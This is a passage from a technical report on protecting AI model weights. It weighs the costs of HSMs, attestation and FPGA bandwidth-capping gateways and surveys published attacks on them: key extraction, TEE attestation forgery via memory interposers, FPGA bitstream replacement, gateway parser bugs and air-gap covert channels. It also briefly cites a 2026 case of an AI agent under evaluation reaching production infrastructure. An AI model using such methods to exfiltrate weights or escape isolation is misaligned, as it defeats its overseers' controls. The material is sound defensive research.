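Holding packets also requires memory. At the chatbot's 40 gigabytes per second, 100 milliseconds of traffic takes up four gigabytes. An FPGA would have to keep most of that in external memory.

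The Secure Gateway Device, which hashes all outgoing data, would need little hardware for the hashing itself. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 12 hashing circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second, more than the chatbot's 320, using 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs around $4,000. They based this on the known rate of one circuit rather than a test of the complete device, whose other functions would have to fit in the remaining 87 percent of the chip. Their own software simulation reached only about 39 megabits per second, though they cite a Google software system that handled 37 gigabits per second on one server.

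Tracking connections could be harder than hashing. Cankaya and colleagues cite a network switch that tracked 200,000 connections and consider that more than enough. But if each reply grows by one token every 30 milliseconds, the chatbot is writing about six million replies at any moment. If each reply had its own connection, the site would need 30 such switches. Letting many replies share a connection would avoid this.

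A year of the chatbot's messages, at 200 bytes per token, takes up 1,260 petabytes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the drives would cost about €22.5 million at early-2026 prices, less than 1 percent of the cost of a data centre this size. Storing one hash per token would take another 200 petabytes, or two petabytes if each hash covered 100 tokens. The drive estimate leaves out backup copies, servers and electricity, but it also assumes very wasteful storage. If the operator kept only the text and rebuilt the standard packaging when needed, the messages would fit into about 32 petabytes, on drives costing less than €600,000.

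The table brings together the main figures. "Outside team" means a group that does not make the product it measured.

| When the operator pays | Cost | Figure | Source | How produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model load | HSM work when 12,500 servers restart | 2 to 12 seconds | Thales, Entrust | Calculation from vendors' rates |
| Model load | Sending weights to each GPU | 3.5 GB/s instead of 51.6 | Asad and Grunseid | Outside team |
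| Request | Wait for first token, overloaded H100 | 22 to 28% longer | Wang and colleagues | Outside team |
| Request | Re-timing at the gateway | 10 to 100 milliseconds | Cankaya and colleagues | Design estimate |
| Token | Throughput lost, B300 | 1.0 to 7.5% | NVIDIA | Vendor |
| Token | Throughput lost, B200, tuned, long replies | 1.5 to 3% | Asad and Grunseid | Outside team |
| Token | Throughput lost, B200, standard software | 34 to 39% | Asad and Grunseid | Outside team |
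| Token | Throughput lost, H100 | 4 to 8% | Chrapek and colleagues | Outside team |
| Token | Throughput lost, H100 | 15.0 to 17.5% | Wang and colleagues | Calculation from outside team's data |
| Token | Throughput overhead as reported, H200 | 35.0 to 62.8% | Schambach and colleagues | Outside team |
| Token | HSMs needed to sign every token | 10,000 | Thales, Entrust | Calculation from vendors' rates |
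| Facility | Hashing all output | 13% of a $4,000 FPGA | Cankaya and colleagues | Calculation |
| Facility | Drives for a year of messages | €22.5 million | Cankaya and colleagues | Calculation |

### When a device fails

Thales gives a mean time between failures of 171,308 hours, or about 20 years. If a replacement takes 24 hours, a site with one HSM would be without it for 1.2 hours per year on average. With two HSMs that fail independently, both would be out of service at the same time for less than a second per year.

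That second figure is too optimistic, because many failures are not independent. A firmware bug, an expired certificate or a mistaken policy can stop both HSMs at once. Manufacturers' reliability figures do not cover these failures. Entrust, for example, states that it calculated its figure of 107,845 hours with a standard method for predicting hardware failures. Servers that are already running can continue without the HSM until their leases expire.

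A gateway that fails closed stops the service immediately. In a one-hour outage, the chatbot would fail to deliver 720 million replies. That is only 0.01 percent of its annual output, whereas a 3 percent loss of throughput over a year amounts to 11 days of output. But customers can adapt to a slightly slower service much more easily than to an hour-long outage, especially if a hospital or bank depends on the service.

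Adding a spare gateway shortens outages but can weaken the bandwidth cap. If both gateways have a full data budget, an intruder who can use both may send out twice as much data as intended. If the spare has no budget, it cannot take over. The operator could transfer the unused budget with a signed order, but someone must then confirm how much data the failed gateway had already sent.

### Audits, rule changes and research

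Software patches that improve performance also require more auditing. NVIDIA's benchmark used a released version of SGLang plus two proposed changes, and Asad and Grunseid applied patches that standard inference programs did not yet include. The model's owner has to review and approve each patched version before the key broker will accept it, so auditing continues as long as the operator installs updates. Skipping the patches may reduce throughput by a third.

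Changes to a gateway's circuit need even more care. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. A device that protects valuable weights would also need formal verification and repeated attack testing by outside specialists. A new cross-domain solution takes years in US defence. An AI company could set itself a faster procedure, but a product team that wants to add images or a new status code next week would still have to wait.

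Engineers also lose some of their performance tools. In confidential mode, NVIDIA's GPUs disable detailed profiling and precise timers because they could leak information about protected data. Asad and Grunseid had to switch on a debug mode to time individual submissions. A key broker should reject debug mode, so engineers would need to study performance problems on separate machines with a less sensitive model.

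Large training runs face a more basic restriction because confidential mode stops network cards from reading and writing GPU memory directly, which is how servers normally exchange data quickly. The data must instead pass through the CPU and its slow encrypted link. The training figures of 11 to 24 percent come from eight GPUs in one server, so they don't cover runs across thousands of servers. The same restriction affects services that process prompts on one group of machines and generate replies on another. The TDISP standard could restore direct access once GPUs and network cards both support it, but Asad and Grunseid did not yet have hardware and drivers that did.

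Nobody has published a figure for how much research is lost to bandwidth caps and isolated networks, although Anthropic has run workloads in prototype networks to find out. A researcher who cannot download a model's internal data, install a new library or try an unapproved program may need days for an experiment that used to take an afternoon. A laboratory can limit this loss by reserving the strictest controls for its most valuable weights and letting staff develop their methods on smaller models elsewhere.

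## How have HSMs and attestation failed?

Attackers have defeated HSMs by extracting keys, by combining permitted commands, and by taking over the computers authorized to send them commands. They have defeated attestation mostly by tampering with a server's memory and then forging the chip's signed report. Researchers demonstrated nearly all of these attacks in laboratories. The exception is the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority.

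### Keys that leaked

In August 2019, Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger Donjon, a cryptocurrency wallet maker's security laboratory, showed at the Black Hat conference that they could take full control of an HSM used by major banks and cloud companies. They did not name its manufacturer. They needed to be able to send the HSM commands but did not need to log in. They extracted all its keys and the administrators' credentials. Another flaw, in the check on firmware signatures, let them install a back door that survived later updates. The manufacturer issued corrected firmware, but this does not protect keys that have already been stolen, so an operator who kept a model's master key in such an HSM would also have to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key.

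Other keys have leaked through side effects of the calculation. In ECDSA, the elliptic-curve signature method behind the P-256 figures in the previous section, the device picks a new secret number k for each signature and calculates

s = (h + r × d) / k

using remainders modulo a large prime. Here h is the hash of the message, d is the private key, and r and s together form the signature. Anyone who has the message and the signature knows h, r and s. If they also learn k, they can rearrange the formula and calculate d. Even a few bits of k are enough if the attacker collects many signatures.

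TPM-FAIL, published in November 2019 by Daniel Moghimi, Berk Sunar, Thomas Eisenbarth and Nadia Heninger, recovered signing keys by measuring how long TPMs took to sign. Intel's firmware TPM and a separate STMicroelectronics chip both signed slightly faster when k, the secret random number used in each signature, was small. An attacker with administrator rights on the computer could extract a signing key from Intel's TPM in 4 to 20 minutes. The team also extracted a VPN server's key over a fast network in about five hours. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip.

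The EUCLEAK attack (September 2024) required physical access. Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab opened a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in, and measured its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes while it signed. The equipment cost about $11,000. The flaw was in a cryptographic library by the chipmaker Infineon, so it also affected other products, including older versions of Yubico's small HSM, the YubiHSM 2. Yubico replaced the library in new devices, but owners of old YubiKeys cannot update the firmware and have to replace the devices.

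### Permitted commands with a forbidden result

An attacker can extract keys from an HSM through its own commands, without breaching its casing. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Mike Bond and Ross Anderson, 2001) includes an attack on the Visa Security Module, which banks used to protect customers' PINs. To prevent any one employee from knowing a key, the module combined two parts held by different people, writing 0 where the parts' bits matched and 1 where they differed. An insider who entered the same part twice therefore created a key of all zeros. The module would then encrypt other keys under this known key and export them, so the insider could decrypt them.

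Bond and Richard Clayton also attacked the IBM 4758, whose hardware had the highest rating under the US standard of the time. An insider with permission to combine key parts needed about 20 minutes with the device, followed by about two days of calculation on a $995 FPGA board. IBM corrected the software in 2002. In 2003, Bond and Piotr Zieliński showed that a bank programmer could find a four-digit PIN in about 15 attempts, instead of an expected 5,000, by varying a table that the PIN-checking command accepted as input.

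The same kind of mistake is possible in PKCS #11, a standard interface that many HSMs still use. Jolyon Clulow pointed out in 2003 that a single key can be allowed both to encrypt other keys for transport and to decrypt ordinary data. A caller could use it to encrypt a secret key, then have the HSM decrypt the result as if it were ordinary data, which would return the secret key in readable form. The remedy is to forbid any key from having both permissions.

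A key broker for model weights could repeat this mistake. If the HSM checks attestations with one command and seals data keys with another, an intruder can skip the check and have the HSM seal the data key to the intruder's own public key. The HSM should therefore offer a single command that does both, just as a gateway should approve an order as a whole. Software can search for dangerous combinations of commands, but only if the HSM has few enough commands to analyse.

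### DigiNotar's valid signatures

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in HSMs, and staff had to insert smart cards to activate them. Intruders entered its network in June 2011 and reached the servers allowed to request signatures. Some keys were permanently active because the servers used them to sign lists of revoked certificates automatically. The intruders had the HSMs sign at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's websites, without needing to steal a key. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. This account comes from Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the break-in.

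No patch could repair the damage. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company went bankrupt in September 2011.

This failure matters most for schemes in which an HSM approves an AI system's outputs, because the attacker needs only a valid signature. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's certificates once they learned of the break-in, but a bank that has paid a fraudulent order may be unable to recover the money. In schemes where the HSM releases keys, an intruder who controls only the broker's requests still needs an approved loader to open the sealed key, provided the HSM checks attestations itself.

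Fox-IT also found that DigiNotar had stored its logs on the compromised servers and that the intruders had tampered with the logs, so nobody could be sure how many certificates they had issued. Comparing the HSM's count of signatures, sent out over a data diode, with the checker's records would expose signatures that bypassed the checker, but not false approvals by a compromised checker. An auditor could find those only by comparing the payments with evidence the checker does not control, such as the suppliers' delivery records.

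### Forged attestations

A processor with a TEE encrypts protected data before writing it to the server's memory modules, so someone who taps the connecting wires sees only encrypted data. In 2020, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed that a tap could still reveal which memory addresses a program was using. Equipment of the kind used in that attack reportedly cost about $170,000. In 2025, researchers built taps for under $1,000. These were interposers, small circuit boards that fit between a memory module and its slot.

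These taps worked because the encryption is deterministic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that, with the same key, the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted result. An attacker can therefore learn to recognise certain values without decrypting them. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers varied the result with every write. Intel gave this up in its server processors to increase protected memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte.

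WireTap used such a tap to extract the key that signs attestations for SGX, Intel's older TEE, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. Battering RAM, an attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a module costing less than €50 to redirect memory accesses and expose protected data. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory.

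*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to DDR5, which current servers use. The researchers observed the memory traffic while a fully updated Intel machine produced a single signature, worked out the secret number k from that traffic, and calculated the private key. With that key they could sign attestations for any software, including software running outside a TEE.

The attack also undermines GPU attestation without breaking NVIDIA's signature. Chuang and colleagues forged an Intel report on the CPU's TEE and combined it with a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer. This works because the GPU report proves only that a real GPU is in confidential mode somewhere, and the check relies on the CPU's TEE to tie that GPU to the right machine. A key broker deceived this way would seal the data key to an ordinary program, which could save the decrypted weights to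 disk.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) went from observing DDR5 memory to changing what the processor reads from it. The researchers' interposer, which costs $159 in parts, silently discards some of the processor's writes. The old contents stay in memory and still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot tell they are out of date. On TDX, Intel's newer TEE, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the launch measurement of a trusted one, so Intel's firmware signed a false report. They did not need to extract a key. Intel had recommended an optional integrity mode as extra protection against Battering RAM, but the DDRop forgery works in that mode too.

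Two other attacks on AMD processors in 2026 needed no physical access. In Fabricked, a malicious cloud company tampers with the motherboard's start-up firmware so that the table protecting virtual machines is never properly set up. *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the attack succeeded every time and also let the attacker forge attestations. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that store the secret but not from writing to them, and write access was enough to recover it. Both attacks assume that the attacker controls the host and its firmware, which a TEE is supposed to withstand.

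| Attack | Disclosed | Affected products | Access needed | What the attacker gained | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV on DDR4 | Server's software and motherboard | Protected data | No software fix; newer Intel chips have a mode that helps |
| WireTap | October 2025 | Intel SGX on DDR4 | Server's software and motherboard | Attestation key | None planned |
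| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Server's software and motherboard | Intel attestation keys; signing keys inside AMD virtual machines | None for current chips |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | AMD EPYC, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Host software and firmware | Protected data, forged attestations | Firmware updates |
| Root secret extraction | May 2026 | AMD EPYC Milan | Host software and firmware | Root secret for all firmware versions | Proposed remedies mostly require chip changes |
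| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 | Server's software and brief access to the motherboard | Protected data and forged attestations on TDX; less on AMD | No simple software fix |

An attestation can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A customer could verify a legitimate server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp. A broker that seals its reply to a key inside the attestation uses a different exchange, but its designers should have it formally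 verified too.

Interposers also threaten the counters that devices use to detect whether someone has restored old data. *Hello Again* (2026) describes attacks on flash chips that hold such counters for AMD and Intel processors. One attack exploits a leaked key in chips from the manufacturer Winbond. Another exploits a flaw in AMD's design and works even if the flash chip is sound. The researchers used this to guess Windows login PINs. A gateway that kept its bandwidth budget in an external memory chip could be vulnerable to a similar attack, which would restore a budget that an intruder had already used up.

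### Why the signature looks the same

The broker verifies a signature using the message, the signature and the public key. This check shows whether someone used the matching private key, but not where they used it. If an attacker copies the key to a laptop and signs there, the signature is as valid as one from the original chip. The chip still has its key and works normally, so its owner may not notice the theft.

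The broker therefore has to look for other evidence of theft. Simultaneous requests from the same processor would be suspicious, as would a request from an unexpected network. But a hosting customer who has extracted a key can avoid both signs by switching off the real server and sending the forged request from the same building. DDRop makes detection harder because the genuine chip signs the false report with a key that never leaked.

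Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the secrecy of this signing key among the guarantees a cloud company must give. They also note that, at SL4 and SL5, RAND requires TEEs to resist physical attacks. The Intel and AMD TEEs in these studies do not meet that requirement on their own.

### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results but say they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel points to a 2021 publication that described this limit. It did not plan to assign official vulnerability numbers to WireTap and Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the newer attack does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential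 computing defenses*.

Vendors do repair flaws that fall within their threat models. In August 2026, for example, Intel (2026) released new microcode, the lowest level of a processor's software, to correct a serious TDX flaw. But Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update could not change the memory encryption.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a developer that runs models in its own guarded building, but much less reassuring when the host is the adversary. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the purpose of a TEE as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. This separation is incomplete if the chip is secure only when its operator guards it honestly. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker could get the brief access that DDRop needs through technicians, tampering during delivery or legal orders.

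Proposals specific to AI often make the same assumption as the vendors. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting the properties of large generative models, excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs from its threat model. Developers who want to rely on such a design in a customer's building have to defend against these physical attacks separately.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that confidential mode restricts access to the GPU's memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted, and warns that someone who probed the hardware could read them. Probing it would be harder than tapping an ordinary memory module, because the GPU's memory is in the same package as the processor. The paper's software scatters and shuffles the weights so that a raw copy is difficult to reassemble. Its stated aim is to make theft harder, and an attacker who controls the serving software can still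 find the layout.

### Which replies would have helped?

| Reply | Leaked keys | Misused commands | Stolen authority | Forged attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical custody | Only if the attacker must handle the device | No | No | Against interposers |
| Tamper response | Only if the attacker must open the device | No | No | Only if it covers the memory |
| Key rotation | Limits later use | No | No | Only while the root secret is safe |
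| Two suppliers in series | Yes, unless they share a flaw | Yes, unless they share a flaw | Only if different people control them | Little, if both have the same weakness |
| FIPS 140-3 certification | Partly | Little | No | No |

Physical custody is the most useful defence against interposers, and operators can make it part of the attestation check. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) adds to the usual attestation a statement signed by the cloud company that the machine is in its data centre. *TEE Anchor* similarly has an organisation vouch for its own machines. A stricter method is to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. If the chatbot's operator listed the processors in its 12,500 servers, a thief could no longer request the weights using a key extracted from a second-hand processor of the same model, and would have to attack a listed server instead. None of these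 methods stops a corrupt technician with access to an approved server, or a hosting customer whose own building counts as the secure place.

Tamper response erases the keys when someone opens the device. It would make an attack like EUCLEAK harder on a full-sized HSM, but it would not have stopped TPM-FAIL, which needed only timing measurements. In a TEE server, the vulnerable wires run between the processor and its memory modules. A sensor inside the processor would not detect an interposer there, so the protected enclosure would have to surround both the processor and the memory. If the CPU handles readable weights, the tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues want for accelerators would also have to cover the CPU and its memory.

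Key rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, provided the thief cannot steal the next one in the same way. AMD built rotation into attestation. Its processors start with a root secret and hash it repeatedly, with fewer repetitions for newer firmware. In simplified form, firmware version 20 receives the secret after 235 hashes and version 21 after 234. Someone who steals the version 20 secret would have to reverse a hash to get version 21's, which is not feasible. But Shen and Qin extracted the root secret, so they could calculate the key for every version, including future ones. Rotation also does not stop a DigiNotar-style intruder, who can ask the HSM to sign with the new key. In 2023, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues advised developers to assume that SGX would break again and called for TEEs with faster, automatic updates.

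When two suppliers' devices are placed in series, an attacker has to defeat both. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted links between SL5 sites to pass through two encryptors from different suppliers. An operator could protect data keys the same way by encrypting each one under master keys in two different HSMs. If each product has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both products have one is 0.25 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a flaw in a component they share, the chance that both are flawed rises to about 2.2 percent.

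EUCLEAK shows that products from different companies can share a flaw when they use the same Infineon library. Intel and AMD processors have different designs, but both encrypt memory deterministically and don't check that the data are current, so combining them would add little protection against interposers. The operator therefore has to ask suppliers which chips, libraries and methods their products use. Two HSMs in series also cause more outages, because the failure of either one stops key release. And if one administrator controls both, an intruder needs only that administrator's account.

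FIPS 140-3 certification gives independent evidence about part of an HSM's design. At Level 1, a laboratory checks that the device uses approved cryptography correctly. Level 2 also requires that tampering leave visible evidence. At Level 3, the device must erase its secrets when someone opens its covers, and must identify each operator individually. Level 4 requires it to detect penetration from any direction and to withstand deliberately induced faults. Thiergart and colleagues set Level 3 as the minimum for their network encryptors.

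A certificate does not show that every permitted sequence of commands is safe. The IBM 4758's top rating applied to its hardware and basic software, while Bond and Clayton attacked the banking software that ran on top. A certificate also does not cover whether the operator gives the right people permission to use the keys, or what happens to a key after it leaves the module for a server. FIPS 140-3 has a section on side channels, but NIST had approved no tests for that section when validation began in 2020. Other schemes test for side channels but can miss them. Infineon's flawed library passed about 80 high-level evaluations under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, over 14 years.

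Certification can introduce a flaw. In 2019, Yubico replaced YubiKeys made for the earlier FIPS 140-2 standard because data left over from a mandatory self-test made their first random numbers after start-up partly predictable. A certificate also applies only to particular versions of the hardware and firmware, so corrected firmware may have to wait months for its own validation. Until then, an operator whose contracts require certified equipment has to either keep running firmware with a known flaw or install the uncertified fix.

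## How have FPGAs and gateways failed?

Researchers have defeated FPGAs mainly by extracting their bitstream or loading a different one. Gateways have failed because the code that reads messages had bugs, management ports were badly protected, or data had another way out. The attacks on FPGAs described here took place in laboratories, but real intruders have broken into commercial gateways.

For a gateway that limits what leaves an AI cluster, keeping attackers from altering or replacing the bitstream matters more than keeping it secret. The operator could publish the chatbot's four-field format and bandwidth cap without helping a thief much, but anyone who can load a different bitstream can remove both limits. A leaked bitstream is serious mainly if it contains a secret key.

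### Flaws that an owner cannot patch

Most FPGAs lose their circuit when the power goes off, so they load the bitstream from a separate memory chip at every start. A fixed part of the FPGA, the configuration engine, reads the bitstream, decrypts it if necessary and sets up the circuit. The owner cannot change this engine, so a flaw in it remains until someone replaces the FPGA.

In April 2020, Ruhr-Universität Bochum announced such a flaw, called Starbleed, in the 7-Series FPGAs from Xilinx, now part of AMD. These chips encrypt the bitstream and use a cryptographic check value, or tag, to detect changes. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, by Ender, Moradi and Paar, identifies two mistakes in this scheme. The chip acts on parts of the bitstream before checking the tag, and the key for making the tag is inside the encrypted bitstream. An attacker can therefore use the chip itself to decrypt the bitstream,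 then forge altered versions that the chip accepts.

Decrypting one complete bitstream took 3 hours and 42 minutes. The attacker needs the encrypted file and access to the FPGA's configuration port, which is normally on the circuit board. If a networked microcontroller loads the bitstream, an intruder who takes it over may be able to attack remotely. Xilinx confirmed the flaw one day after the researchers reported it, and agreed that only new silicon could fix it. At the time, the 7-Series brought in about 35 percent of the company's revenue, and Ender and colleagues note that FPGAs can stay in use for decades.

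Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough Silicon Scanning Discovers Backdoor in Military Chip*, reported a hidden function in the ProASIC3, an FPGA sold for military and industrial use. They extracted the key that activates it by measuring the chip's physical emissions. They said an attacker with that key could switch off the chip's security, read its bitstream and reprogram it, even if the owner had locked the chip. The report led to a dispute over whether the function was a deliberate backdoor.

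The manufacturer, Microsemi, denied designing any feature to bypass the user's security. According to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*, the company said the chip had an internal test facility, disabled in all shipped devices, that nobody could enter on a customer's chip without the customer's passcode. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, says Microsemi later confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. He also denies having claimed, as some press reports suggested, that China put it there.

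Both sides therefore accept that a test function exists, but they disagree about whether it should be called a "backdoor" and whether the customer's passcode protects it. The manufacturer's intentions make little difference to a gateway's owner if an attacker can extract the activation key. Skorobogatov says extra protection can make the attack slower and more expensive, but only a new chip design would remove the problem.

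Thrangrycat, disclosed in May 2019, was a flaw in how Cisco used an FPGA. Cisco's Trust Anchor module checks a router's start-up software and resets the router's processor if the check fails. Kataria, Housley and colleagues found in *Defeating Cisco Trust Anchor* that the module's FPGA in one router, a Xilinx Spartan-6, could not authenticate its own bitstream. Cisco's update program did not check the bitstream either. An intruder with root (full administrator) access to the router could therefore reprogram the FPGA that was supposed to detect tampering.

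Kataria and colleagues changed 15 bytes of the bitstream, plus the checksums that detect accidental errors. The altered FPGA could no longer reset the processor, and it blocked updates to its own bitstream. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-012* (2019) warned that a successful attack could also leave a device unusable until its owner replaced the hardware. Cisco released or prepared patches, but the researchers say a proper fix requires different hardware.

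The newer Xilinx UltraScale and UltraScale+ FPGAs have stronger checks. The owner can permanently burn fuses in the chip so that it accepts only encrypted bitstreams, only signed ones, or only those that are both. The 2020 Starbleed attack did not work on these families, but Ender, Hahn and colleagues (*JustSTART*, 2024) found a way past the signature check. They used fuzzing, which means sending a device many slightly altered inputs and looking for unexpected behaviour. In 17 hours they tried 32,768 bitstreams with invalid signatures, and two started the chip.

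This flaw can't be patched either, but attackers can exploit it only with unencrypted bitstreams, so owners can block it by requiring encryption. JustSTART recommends requiring signatures as well, because they stop Starbleed.

A gateway's designer could easily assume, wrongly, that signatures alone are enough because the circuit need not be secret. A US Defense Department report on FPGA assurance recommended only authentication to prevent an attacker from swapping the bitstream. Xilinx agreed to update its documentation.

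| Case | Property lost | Access needed | Consequence for a gateway | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProASIC3 (2012) | Secrecy and authenticity of the bitstream, according to the researchers | Connection to the chip | Attacker can replace the filter | New chip design |
| Thrangrycat (2019) | Authenticity | Root rights on the device | Attacker can disable the control and block repairs | Patches help; a full fix needs new hardware |
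| Starbleed (2020) | Secrecy and authenticity | Encrypted file and configuration port | Attacker can replace the filter and read embedded keys | Newer chip |
| JustSTART (2024) | Authenticity | Ability to supply a bitstream | Attacker can replace the filter | Require encryption as well as signatures |

### Can a factory sabotage a circuit it has never seen?

FPGAs appear less vulnerable than ASICs to sabotage during manufacture. An ASIC's designer sends the complete layout to the factory, so a saboteur there can find the circuit that counts outgoing bytes and alter it. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of unconfigured cells. The owner later decides which cells will count the bytes, and can choose different ones in the next version.

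This makes a precisely targeted change much harder, but a saboteur could instead target the configuration engine, which every bitstream passes through and whose position and function the manufacturer knows. A hidden command there could replace any circuit the owner loads. Starbleed, JustSTART and the ProASIC3 function all involve this fixed part of the chip, although nobody has shown that a saboteur planted any of them.

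The input and output pins are also fixed. Spartan-6 chips have between 150 and 550 pins but tens of thousands of logic cells. Kataria and colleagues worked out which settings controlled the Trust Anchor's pins and disabled the pin that could reset the processor, without trying to understand the chip's logic. A saboteur could similarly concentrate on the circuits that connect a gateway to its network cables.

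An attacker who obtains the finished bitstream doesn't have to predict the owner's design. Using only limited knowledge of the file format, researchers have built tools that insert new circuits into an existing 7-Series bitstream and connect them to the original design. The FPGA's manufacturer usually also supplies the design software, so a compromised version of that software would have access to the owner's entire circuit.

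Inspecting the chip cannot rule out tampering. The survey that Cankaya and colleagues cite lists threats such as malicious circuit designs bought from other companies, transistors with subtly altered chemistry, and substituted silicon inside a genuine package. An FPGA therefore protects best against a factory that wants to sabotage one function, and much less against one that wants general control of the chip.

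### Errors in parsers, tools and updates

A gateway has to read messages from untrusted machines, so its parser is an obvious target. In May 2023 Barracuda Networks disclosed an attack on its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that inspects e-mail. The appliance inserted file names from attached archives into a system command without checking them properly, so an attacker could run commands on it by sending an archive that contained a specially written file name. Intruders had exploited this flaw since October 2022. Barracuda released patches, then told affected customers to replace the appliances.

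A parser built as a fixed circuit has no system commands for an attacker to run, but it can still apply its rule incorrectly. Suppose the engineer of the chatbot's gateway has the bandwidth meter store the length of the text in 12 bits. Twelve bits can count only to 4,095 before restarting at zero, so a text of 4,097 bytes counts as one byte. With the seven bytes of other fields, the gateway sends 4,104 bytes but counts only eight toward the cap. A theft that the cap was meant to stretch over a year would take about 17 hours. Tests with short messages would not reveal the error.

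Design tools can introduce errors into a correct design. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (2020), Yann Herklotz and John Wickerson tested four such tools on randomly generated circuits. Three of the tools sometimes produced a circuit that behaved differently from the original. Herklotz and Wickerson reported 11 bugs, and the tools' developers had fixed six of them by the time of publication.

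Those bugs were accidents, but an intruder in the build system could cause the same kind of mismatch deliberately. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added a back door to the company's network-management software during the build. SolarWinds then signed the software and sent it to thousands of customers as a normal update. A bitstream altered before signing would also carry a valid signature.

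To guard against this, two teams could build the bitstream on separate machines and compare the files, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose for the loader that handles the weights. The comparison would reveal tampering with one of the machines, but it would miss a compromised tool that both teams used, because their files would match.

An attacker who can write to the memory chip could also restore an old, correctly signed bitstream that still has the 12-bit error. To prevent this rollback, the FPGA needs a record of the lowest version it may load, in a form that nobody can reset, such as fuses.

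Intruders can use management ports to change a filter without sending anything through it. CERT/CC's *Cisco Trust Anchor module (TAm) improperly checks code* (2019) describes a second flaw, in the web page for administering the same family of devices, that let a logged-in remote user run commands as root. Thrangrycat alone required control of the router's operating system, but combining the two flaws let an attacker start from across a network. In October 2023, intruders used a new flaw in Cisco's web interface to create administrator accounts on tens of thousands of devices without logging in first.

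This is another reason for staff to change the circuit of a model-weight gateway only in person. They also need to block the debugging connector on the circuit board, because engineers often leave it in place after development and it may connect directly to the configuration engine.

### Another way out

An operator can easily overlook a route around the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues count links to the company's other sites as outside connections. An operator who guarded only the internet connection could lose the weights through a private line to a less secure office.

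The same problem can occur within a single chip. The chip El-Hadedy used for his approval gate has two general-purpose ports between its processor and its programmable logic, so the designer has to make sure neither port bypasses the gate.

In 2026, AI models under evaluation reached real systems because developers had misconfigured the isolation around them. El-Hadedy cites an incident that year in which an AI agent got into production machine-learning infrastructure, and concludes that software with valid credentials may still misbehave. These cases are good evidence that an operator has to check every route instead of relying on the intended one, but they do not establish that a hardware gateway would have prevented the intrusions.

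Routes can also open when a device fails. Many security appliances that sit in the middle of a network cable have a bypass relay, which joins the two ends of the cable when the appliance loses power. This suits an office that wants to stay online even if its filter fails. If such an appliance guarded model weights, an intruder could remove the bandwidth cap by cutting the power or crashing the device.

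Cisco's Trust Anchor failed open for a different reason. The processor could run unless the FPGA stopped it, so disabling one pin removed the control. Even an unaltered module let unverified start-up software run for about 100 seconds before resetting the processor. In that time, the public chatbot's normal connection could carry four terabytes, four times the size of its weights. In a gateway, the FPGA's circuit should instead be the only path between the two cables, so that nothing passes when the chip stops.

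### Radio, power lines and heat

Computers also give off signals that no network gateway can filter. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have shown that malicious software can use these signals to send data from an isolated machine. The software varies the machine's activity in a pattern, and a nearby receiver picks up the resulting changes in the signals. The table shows how long it would take to send the 256-bit data key and the one terabyte of weights at the speeds they reported.

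| Demonstration | Signal | Reported speed | Time for the key | Time for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMBO (2024) | Radio waves from memory modules | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| PowerHammer (2018), tapping the computer's own power cable | Changes in current | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 250 years |
| PowerHammer (2018), tapping the building's electrical panel | Changes in current | 10 bits per second | 26 seconds | 25,000 years |
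| BitWhisper (2015) | Heat between neighbouring computers | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |

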